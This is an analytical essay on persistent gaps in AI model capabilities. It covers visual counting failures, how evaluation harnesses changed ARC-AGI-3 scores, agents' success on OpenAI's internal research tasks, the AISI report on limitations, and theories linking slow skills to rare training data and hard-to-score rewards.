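Every model in the table that took both parts did worse on pictures than on text, so rival companies share the lag. Models were improving on picture questions nearly as fast as on text questions, but from a much lower starting point. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models eliminated 34% of their errors on picture questions and 46% of their errors on text. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's models eliminated 48% and 58%. With only 43 picture questions, each picture score has a standard error of six or seven points, so the apparent stall between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that progress slowed.

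Models looked worse on specific visual skills. No model scored above 57% on counting objects in pictures, and many scored between 30% and 40%. The best score on recognizing attributes and patterns was 42%. The counting test had 21 questions and the attribute and pattern test had only six, but the counting result agrees with larger tests by other groups.

Part of the shortfall on pictures came from inconsistency. Gemini 3 Flash answered 64.5% of the picture questions correctly on average but 83.7% correctly at least once in four attempts, so it evidently had some ability to solve many of the questions it often got wrong.

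The text results suggest that collected failures can overstate the weaknesses of leading models. GPT-5 was already available when the students wrote their questions, yet it later got 70.6% of the text questions right, so many of the original failures probably came from other models, weaker settings or chance. The benchmark also has no human baseline, as Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge, so the claim that people find the questions easy rests on the judgement of the students and the researchers.

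Closed models, which developers offer only through their own services, did better than open-weight ones. The best closed model led by about 10 points on text and 18 on pictures. Some of this gap reflects general capability, but Santelmo and colleagues also compared models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten established text benchmarks. The open-weight models still tended to do worse on the blind spots. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimized these models for widely used tests. The result is more persuasive because the students had aimed their questions at two frontier chatbots, which were probably closed models, and this should have put closed models at a disadvantage. It also means that some of the weaknesses are not shared across the industry, since closed models have already overcome them.

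Giving models a Python environment did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 61.8% to 70.8% on the text questions, but GPT-5.4 fell from 78.9% to 73.6%. Models often wrote correct code but miscopied the question's text into it.

Image models are improving quickly at drawing tasks such as a dog with five legs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 22.6% right, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Image got 53.6%. The best image model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, scored 54.8%. That is still low for instructions that are easy to understand, although many people would find it harder to draw the pictures than to check them.

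A smaller test from May 2026 concerns spatial reasoning. Staff at Epoch AI laid out and labeled the pieces of an item of IKEA furniture, then gave models the instruction manual and asked at which step each piece first appears. To answer, a model has to match photographs of the parts with line drawings and tell similar parts apart. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the top models scored around 40%. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour, but there is no good figure for their accuracy. One piece of furniture is also a very small sample. The article also offers the impression that visual and spatial reasoning lagged behind reasoning in text but was improving rapidly.

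Newer results on spatial tasks are mixed. In May the same article described ARC-AGI as arguably another visual benchmark on which people still beat AI. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games on a colored grid, whose rules players must work out for themselves. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it and beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels. However, a model can receive the grid as a list of cell colors, so it may not need to see well to win. The spatial errors in Humanity's First Exam involve actual images, and they were still the largest group of mistakes two months after OpenAI's report.

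### Research work inside OpenAI

Gaps also appear in the work companies give their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August 1 to October 18 the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving. Inference and serving software runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

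The 54-point difference is striking because both kinds of task are part of building AI systems, but it may not be a lag. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and skilled engineers might also find it much harder than watching a training run. Without human success rates for the same assignments, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the agents and how much to the tasks. The figures also come from one company over eleven weeks. They show that success varies widely within one occupation, but they don't show that the weakness is persistent or that other developers' agents share it.

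OpenAI reports that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

This effect could be large, and it could hide progress or exaggerate it. Suppose agents' success rate stays at 90% on easy tasks and rises from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If researchers respond by increasing hard tasks from one quarter to three quarters of what they delegate, the overall success rate falls from 70% to 45%, even though the agents have improved. A low success rate for serving code might therefore partly reflect researchers' willingness to delegate difficult work.

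### What experts thought was missing

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines what stops AI from automating most cognitive labor. It summarizes interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, a literature review and a workshop with AISI's own researchers. Most interviewees expected scaling up language models to be enough to achieve this automation. AISI chose them to study obstacles in the relatively near future, and it says the report does not represent the full range of expert opinion. People who expect a change of approach to be necessary might have identified different obstacles.

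The report lists eight limitations, and the summary describes six of them. Models struggled with work that is hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, and messy real-world environments. They were unreliable, adapted poorly to particular jobs, and rarely produced original insights of scientific value.

The last of these, a lack of original insight, is the most out of date. Most of the interviewees agreed that it was a major shortcoming, and AISI noted that agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. But on May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the 80-year-old unit distance problem by disproving a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The criticism no longer fits the leading models, at least in mathematics.

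Models seem to be much worse at choosing research questions than at tackling famous conjectures. R&D World describes an experiment in which agents with budgets of $3,000 worked on research for six days. They could review literature, write code, run experiments and produce papers, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback. Their papers received "reject" and "strong reject" scores, though many papers by human researchers also get rejected. The gap may exist because a famous conjecture is a precise question that mathematicians already consider important, while these agents had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing.

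The limit on long tasks has also moved. AISI wrote that people kept an advantage on tasks of more than a few hours, but that this could change soon. By May, according to Epoch AI's article, AI could apparently complete some software projects that might take people weeks, particularly when the goal was precisely specified. OpenAI's figure of 35% for tasks of four to eight hours is much less impressive, but it covers whatever researchers happened to delegate, and a person had to describe each task to the agent. Task length is probably a poor guide to whether a model can do a task unless the tasks being compared are similar in kind.

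There is less evidence that models can now handle messy environments. AISI's main example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine business that failed to make a profit. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the best model yet at operating computers and browsers, which would help with such work, but running a business also involves dealing with people and setting priorities. Humanity's First Exam suggests that unreliability on easy questions has become a small problem for the best models but remains a large one for weaker models.

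In the tests, the clearest weakness the models share is visual perception, but it is not among AISI's six limitations. The experts were considering obstacles to automating jobs, and miscounting objects is a minor obstacle in most office work. A task can therefore be a good candidate for a sinkhole without mattering much to the economy.

The table summarizes the main gaps. Only counting has both a substantial human comparison and evidence from many developers.

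| Gap | Related strong ability | Size | How long it has lasted | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in pictures | Answering text questions | Best model completed 13% of PhysCount sets, against 96% for people; best score on the students' counting questions was 57% | Since CLIP, in changing forms | October 2026, Lu and colleagues; July 2026, Santelmo and colleagues |
| Judging positions and matching parts in pictures | Grid games (99.9% on ARC-AGI-3) | About 40% on the furniture manual; 31% of wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam | Unclear, because the tests are new | November 2026, Rojas; May 2026, Epoch AI |
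| Drawing pictures to exact instructions | Answering text questions (84%) | Best model got 55% | Closing quickly between model generations | July 2026, Santelmo and colleagues |
| Answering easy questions correctly every time | Answering them once | Best model fell from 97.8% to 92.4%; top five averaged 85.8% | One set of results | November 2026, Kelly and colleagues |
| Writing code that serves models | Monitoring training runs | 25% against 79% | One period of eleven weeks | November 2026, EconoTimes |
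| Choosing research ideas and using feedback | Writing code and running experiments | Papers scored "reject" or "strong reject" | Unclear; experts had described a similar problem earlier | Late 2026, R&D World |

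## The view that the fault lies in the test

Some apparent gaps may come from the tests rather than the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the grid games of ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the failure to the harness, which kept erasing what the model had worked out.

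The general argument runs as follows:

1. A score is the joint result of a model, a harness, a set of questions and a scoring rule.
2. A low score is therefore evidence of inability only if the harness lets the model use the ability, the questions have clear and correct answers, and the scoring rule gives credit for success.
3. Many tests that seem to reveal a gap fail at least one of these requirements.
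4. So many apparent gaps are not evidence of inability.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is a claim about particular tests, so it needs checking test by test. ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually well-documented case because several groups ran the same models on it with different harnesses.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, after two benchmarks of static puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels, and the later ones combine lessons from the earlier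 ones. Most games take a person only a few minutes.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 private games for a competition. ARC Prize made the public games easier on purpose, so a score on one set is weak evidence of a score on another. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

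The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the human baseline h comes from a player near the middle of those who completed it, such as the third best of five. If the model completes the level in a actions, it earns (h/a)². A level that it doesn't complete earns nothing. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

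game score = Σ l × (hₗ / aₗ)² / Σ l

The benchmark score is the average over all games. Models can earn a little extra, within limits, on levels where they beat the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason or run code for any length of time without penalty.

This rule heavily penalizes slow play. A model that finishes all six levels of a game with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. A model that matches the human pace for three levels and then gets stuck scores 29%. A model that clears only the first level of every six-level game, with three times the human number of actions, scores 0.5%. The best score at launch, by Claude Opus 4.6 on the semi-private games, was also 0.5%. A model can therefore score near zero despite some early success.

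ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average tester would score 48%.

### The two settings

ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps a text record of the game and the model's visible replies, which the model can use to leave notes for itself. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, and it drops the oldest messages when the record exceeds 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again on every turn from only its old moves and brief notes, and in long games it lost the early moves as well.

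OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the earlier reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced the old part with a summary (compaction). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and trains its models to work with them.

The change to the harness cut GPT-5.6 Sol's gap with the average tester, who scored 48%, from 35 points to 10. The gap was still 62 points against a human score of 100%, so measuring how far the model trailed ordinary people required correcting the human baseline as well as the harness.

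OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate them by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. With a close copy of the Standard harness, the model averaged 9.2. When the harness summarized old turns instead of dropping them, the average rose to 63.1. It reached 71.8 with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, which summarizes old turns and also sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it in the developer's own format. Summaries alone closed 86% of the gap between the Standard copy and the Provider Adapter.

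These shares are rough. Each average uses only one counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard copy on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also picked games on which the Adapter already had a large advantage. The Standard harness includes a sentence inviting the model to carry notes forward. When Lencevicius removed this sentence from the version with summaries, the average fell from 63.1 to 36.3. Preserved reasoning can look nearly useless or quite important, depending on the order in which one adds the parts.

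A simpler experiment in the same paper shows when lost history matters. A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, was given a fact early in a series of steps and needed it later to choose among ten options. With the full history, it chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped the early steps and the model could not look the fact up, it chose correctly 7.5% of the time, which is about chance. When it could look the fact up, it did so and always chose correctly.

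In ARC-AGI-3, the grid does not display the rules, so a player must infer much of what it needs to know. A model that forgets an inference can repeat the experiment that led to it, but each repetition uses up actions and lowers the score. The penalty for extra actions is squared, which magnifies the effect of forgetting.

### From 8% to 100%

Other groups scored much higher than OpenAI on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and then plans its moves inside the program, where mistakes don't use up actions. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%.

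Whenever Schema scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. If a harness had an 80% chance of playing any game perfectly and otherwise scored zero, rerunning its failures once would raise its expected score from 80% to 96%. But a second attempt can at most double a score of 13%, so most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement must have come from the harness. The full paper, *Schema* (2026), also uses only the 25 public games, because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use.

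In August, NVIDIA (2026) connected the games to AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. Running on Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. The 30% baseline that NVIDIA compares this with appears to be Opus 5's score on the harder semi-private games. The Decoder made a similar comparison when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%.

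The first near-perfect score on the semi-private games came in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose with reasoning effort, from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Adapter, it scored at least 98% at each of these levels.

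*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, when it should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction or some other feature of the Adapter therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement, which fits what Lencevicius found with Gemini.

Open models improved too. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. (Despite its name, this leaderboard apparently does not use the 25 public games.) The system ran a compressed version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. Its agents tested their guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions. They kept files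 of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which they could still read after the earlier conversation was no longer available. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one, so better notes do not fully explain it.

ARC Prize released its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the Adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with the Standard harness at 81.2%. The winner of the competition, which requires entries to run offline, scored 72.56%.

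The table shows percentage scores. The model and the set of games are both the same only within a row. The December results are presumably for semi-private games, since ARC Prize keeps scores on public games off its official leaderboard.

| Model (2026) | Games | Standard harness | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Semi-private | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Semi-private | 7.8 | – |
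| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3 | 38.3 (OpenAI's), 95.4 (Schema) |
| Claude Opus 5 (summer) | Semi-private | 30.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (August) | Public | – | 100 (AVO) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Semi-private | 62.7 | 99.9 (Adapter) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | Semi-private | 49.8 | 97.5 (Adapter) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Semi-private | 70.3 | 100 (Adapter) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | Semi-private | 81.2 | – |

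### How much the models themselves improved

The best score with the Standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December, which would not have happened if the harness had been the whole problem. The harness's prompt seems to have gained the sentence inviting models to carry notes forward. But weaker models could already leave notes in their replies, and one clearer sentence is unlikely to explain a rise of 80 points.

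Constantin notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points, and switching to the Adapter then added 37. The split is different if the harness is changed first. OpenAI's settings gave Sol 25 more points on the public games, and if they would have done the same on the semi-private games, the newer model accounts for the remaining 67. In both estimates, the model made more difference than the harness.

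A serious limit on the view that the test was at fault is that models really were bad at these games in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The harness did exaggerate this weakness, and it continued to hide part of what newer models could do.

Some of the remaining shortfall with the Standard harness may also reflect a real weakness, though not at learning games. To play well with that harness, a model must decide what to write down before it forgets. In Lencevicius' experiment with the ten options, gpt-6-luna wrote down the crucial fact in only 21.5% of the episodes in which it was invited to take notes and the early steps were then dropped. It used the fact whenever its notes included it. A person with no memory of the last five minutes would need the same skill, but few jobs require it.

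### Revealing an ability or supplying one

A better harness can show what a model can do, or it can do part of the work itself. ARC Prize demonstrates the extreme case with a harness that replays recorded human moves. It scores 100% on the public games and would do so with any model attached. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this as one reason for using a minimal harness on the official leaderboard. ARC Prize also wants to measure how well a system handles problems it wasn't prepared for, and its human testers had no briefing, training or tools. Giving every model the same short prompt also makes the results easier to compare.

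ARC Prize had some evidence that special harnesses generalize poorly. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game it scored 0% both times. ARC Prize concludes that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. However, the game with the 97.1% score was not one of the three the researchers had worked with, so the evidence suggests that harnesses generalize to some new games but not others.

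François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if they report the settings and costs clearly. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, is a sensible compromise. The Standard score shows how well a model performs in a deliberately bare set-up, and the Adapter score is closer to what users will get.

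To decide whether a harness reveals an ability or supplies one, researchers can ask whether the added part contains knowledge of the task or only provides the memory that any worker would have. An employer who erased an office worker's notes and memory of the morning's reasoning every few minutes would learn little about the worker's competence. By this criterion, preserved reasoning and compaction reveal an ability, since neither contains any information about grid games, while recorded human moves supply one because they consist of knowledge about how to play.

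*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a harness that also fails it, although less badly. The software finds the objects on the grid and describes them to the model in text. A high score with this help shows that the model can plan once it knows what is there, but picking out objects is part of what the games test. Such a harness can help diagnose which step a model cannot do unaided.

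Schema is harder to classify because it contains no facts about particular games but prescribes a method, and choosing a good method is part of playing well. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gives evidence that method can matter more than stored knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 65.8% of the levels in a series of ARC-AGI-3 games with an open harness called Prime Agent, and 25.8% without it. Erasing what the harness had saved from earlier games did not change the 65.8% score, so the improvement came from the way the harness made the model play.

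In cases like these, the harness shows that a model can carry out a method when told to, but not that the model would have thought of it. The remaining gap is narrower than the original score suggested, and developers may be able to close it with training, as seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, which is close to what Schema had required earlier models to do. ARC Prize had predicted this kind of shift in its technical report, noting that chain of thought also began as something researchers added from outside, before OpenAI built it into a model.

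In doubtful cases, it can also help to test the harness on games its designers have never seen and on unrelated work. The public scores for Schema and AVO do not come from unseen games. Unrelated work is a point in AVO's favour, because NVIDIA had already used the same agent on graphics-chip code, although the agent still needed tools specific to the games.

Researchers can also run several models with several harnesses and estimate the effect of each. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses this design on six benchmarks, with four repetitions of every task. The repetitions matter because with only one run of each combination, as in Lencevicius' four games, researchers can wrongly blame the harness for an unlucky run.

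### Ambiguous and wrongly marked questions

A test can also create a false gap through bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses credit for a correct answer. If a question has two reasonable readings, a model may lose credit for choosing the one the author didn't intend.

Faulty questions distort a benchmark most when researchers select questions that models fail. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. It gets 98 sound questions wrong and is also marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones. If the researchers keep only the 118 questions marked wrong, faulty questions make up 17% of the new benchmark, up from 2% of the original. A model that answered every question correctly would then score only 83%, and researchers could easily mistake a plateau just below that level for a lasting weakness.

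Faulty questions also matter more as models improve. On the original 1,000 questions, a model that gets 98% of the sound ones right makes about 20 real errors and is wrongly marked down on about 20 more, so about half of its apparent failures are mistakes in the test. Researchers should therefore recheck the answer key when several strong models agree on an answer that it marks wrong, though the models may share a mistake.

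Human testing catches many of these problems. When many testers got stuck at the same level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, ARC Prize watched recordings of their play to find out whether the rules were unclear. It also sent games back to their developers if too few people could finish them. Many of the games that passed had six or more successful testers, but a game could pass if only two of its ten testers finished it. A model that gets stuck on such a game does no worse than most of its testers.

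A high human score is better protection against errors in the answer key. People got nearly every question set in PhysCount right, so the key cannot contain many wrong answers, since those would have lowered the human score too. Lost memory cannot explain the models' low scores on PhysCount, because each set concerns a single photograph. Asking Qwen3.8-27B all the questions about a scene together helped, but the model was still 72 points behind people.

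## The view that gaps follow training data and rewards

Models would still be far behind people at counting even with better tests, so at least some gaps must come from the models themselves. One possible cause is what developers train them on. In pre-training, a network learns whatever helps it predict its data, so it gets little practice at skills that rarely help. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever is rewarded, which does little for skills that are hard to score. On this view, models lag where examples are few or success is hard to reward, and they should catch up when developers supply more examples or rewards.

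### Rare skills arrive late

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a simple account of how rarity delays a skill. They suppose that predicting text draws on a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. Adding two numbers might be one, and continuing a numbered list another. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with predictions much more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.

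If k is a quantum's rank, with 1 for the most often used, the share of predictions that rely on it follows a power law:

pₖ ∝ 1 / k^(1 + α)

Here α is a positive number, and a larger α makes the frequencies fall off faster. Michaud and colleagues also assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A dataset of D examples contains about D × pₖ that use quantum k, so the network learns it once

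D × pₖ ≥ τ

A skill therefore requires τ / pₖ of data, so a skill that appears 1,000 times less often needs 1,000 times as much data. If each generation of models trains on ten times as much data as the last, models learn the rarer skill three generations later. The table shows an invented case in which τ is 10,000, one training example in a million uses skill A, and one in a billion uses skill B.

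| Generation | Training examples | Examples of skill A | Examples of skill B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10,000 (learned) | 10 |
| 2 | 100 billion | 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10 trillion | 10 million | 10,000 (learned) |

For three generations, models have skill A but fail completely at skill B. If rival companies train on similar data, their models fail at B too, and B looks like a capability sinkhole. Models then gain B with no change of architecture. If the training data only tripled with each generation, the wait would be seven generations instead of three.

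The theory also explains why pre-training only weakly favors learning rare skills. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from one family of language models. With that value, ten times as much data lets a network learn about eight times as many quanta but removes only about 16% of the prediction error that further learning could remove. The reduction is small because most of the newly learned skills are needed too rarely to have much effect on the average error.

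Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with this structure. Each example was a string of ones and zeros, and the first part indicated which of 500 puzzles to solve. Each puzzle asked whether the sum of three particular digits out of 100 was odd or even. The most common puzzle appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. As the training set grew from 10,000 examples to 5 million, the average error fell smoothly, but the networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the results were likely to agree with the theory because the data were designed to match it.

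The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family of open research models, predictions of most words improved gradually as the models got bigger, so either most words draw on many quanta or the skills aren't discrete. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by whether they seemed to use the same internal machinery. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank with a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. But the explanation of gaps doesn't depend on discreteness, because a skill that improves gradually with practice will still improve later if practice is rare.

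Researchers have since proposed other explanations for the order in which networks learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another. This model predicts that error falls at the same rate with training time as with network size, whereas the quantization model predicts that it falls more slowly with training time. Published results seem closer to the Domino prediction. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys accounts in which skills have prerequisites and cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model could therefore learn a rare skill early if that skill combines common ones, or late if it depends on another rare skill.

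Uneven frequencies also occur outside text. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of board positions followed a power law when AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, played Connect Four and Pentago. Rarity may also explain why the 15-puzzle network failed one move from the solution, since probably none of its million training games started that close.

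For counting, the frequency that matters is how often the number of objects helps to predict the training data. This can be low even if pictures of many objects are common, because people who post a photograph of a flock of starlings rarely say how many birds there are. Captions that mention two dogs are surely more common than captions that mention nineteen. This may be one reason models do better with small numbers, though larger groups are also harder to count.

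Languages with little written text are useful for testing the theory, because an exam can be translated without changing its subject. Suppose a language has a thousandth as much text as English. If training data grow tenfold with each generation of models, the quantization model implies that skills specific to that language, such as understanding its idioms, will appear about three generations after their English equivalents. Arithmetic should not be delayed in this way, because a model can learn it in English. Once a model can read questions in the language, it should do much worse than in English on idioms but only slightly worse on arithmetic.

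Training on the same data again does not solve the problem, because repetition gives a network more practice on the examples it has but no new examples of rare skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to repeated training and assumes that, to learn a skill, a network needs a minimum amount of distinct text that uses it.

### Gaps between known points

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents tasks as points on a line. The model knows the answers at some points, which lie at random along the line, and has to interpolate between them. Neighboring tasks have similar answers, but the answers drift unpredictably with distance. If a task lies in a gap of length X, at a distance d from one end, the model's expected squared error is

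d × (X − d) / X

The error is zero at either end of the gap and greatest in the middle, where it is X/4. A model can therefore be much more reliable on one of two similar-looking tasks if only that task is close to something it has learned.

Gans illustrates the main result with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 meters long. The average span is 5 meters, but long spans make up 80% of the distance, so for a person crossing the bridge, the span underfoot averages 6.8 meters. Users likewise run into a model's weak spots more often than its average gap would suggest. If the known points are random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark would miss this effect if it gave every gap equal weight, but not if it sampled tasks the way users do.

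Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Similarly, scaling up a model shrinks its errors but leaves them no less uneven relative to their average.

Chance gaps explain jaggedness well, but they do not explain sinkholes, because they soon fill as known points are added. If a stretch of tasks has a 37% chance of containing no known point, doubling the density of known points twice lowers that chance to below 2%. For models to lag on the same task over many generations, new points have to keep landing elsewhere. That would happen if training data were always thin in one region, as they are for rare skills in the quantization model. A region with a thousandth of the usual density of known points has gaps that are, on average, a thousand times as long.

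### Why checkable tasks should improve fastest

Reinforcement learning lets a model generate its own training data, as long as something can score its attempts. A computer can quickly check a million answers to mathematics problems. An expert who spent half an hour judging each of a million research proposals would need about 250 years of full-time work.

Another difficulty, besides cost, is that rewards for some work tend to be late and unreliable. AISI notes that the effects of a strategic decision can take a long time to appear and are hard to attribute to a particular action, and that aesthetic and intuitive judgements are hard to rate objectively.

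Even a perfect checker helps little until the model sometimes succeeds. If the model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries and makes 16 attempts at each problem, about 98% of the problems produce no successful attempt to reinforce. Progress on a checkable task can therefore look stuck for a while and then speed up.

The explanation predicts that mathematics and programming will improve fastest, and recent progress fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, and suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this set-up. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so acceleration would be hard to detect. Mathematics and programming also benefit from a great deal of written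 material and unusually precise questions, so their rapid progress alone cannot show how much automatic checking contributed.

Counting is hard for this part of the view to explain. Whole-number answers are very easy to check, and software can draw any number of scenes with known contents. If automatic checking were enough, counting should have improved along with algebra. A defender can reply that developers train for what customers want, and few customers want to count objects reflected in a mirror. That is plausible, but it would mean the gap comes from developers' priorities rather than from limits on what they can reward.

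### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

In its strictest form, the reward explanation implies that models do not improve on tasks where success is hard to score. The evaluation organization METR has evidence against this. It measures progress by time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

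But models were still not good at these tasks. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are compatible with large improvements, because designs can get much better without becoming useful.

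In an earlier test, METR (2026) found a similar contrast within one model. Claude Mythos 5 solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured research judgement more systematically. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the model was clearly worse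 than people and perhaps only slightly better than chance. However, the test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

The reward explanation could still be right in a milder form, in which hard-to-score tasks improve more slowly. The evidence on speed is mixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, found much lower performance on messier, less structured tasks. But a review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, notes that the rate of improvement was similar on messy and neat tasks. If the time horizon on messy tasks were a tenth as long as on neat ones, and both doubled every 3.6 months, performance on messy tasks would keep improving but stay about a year behind.

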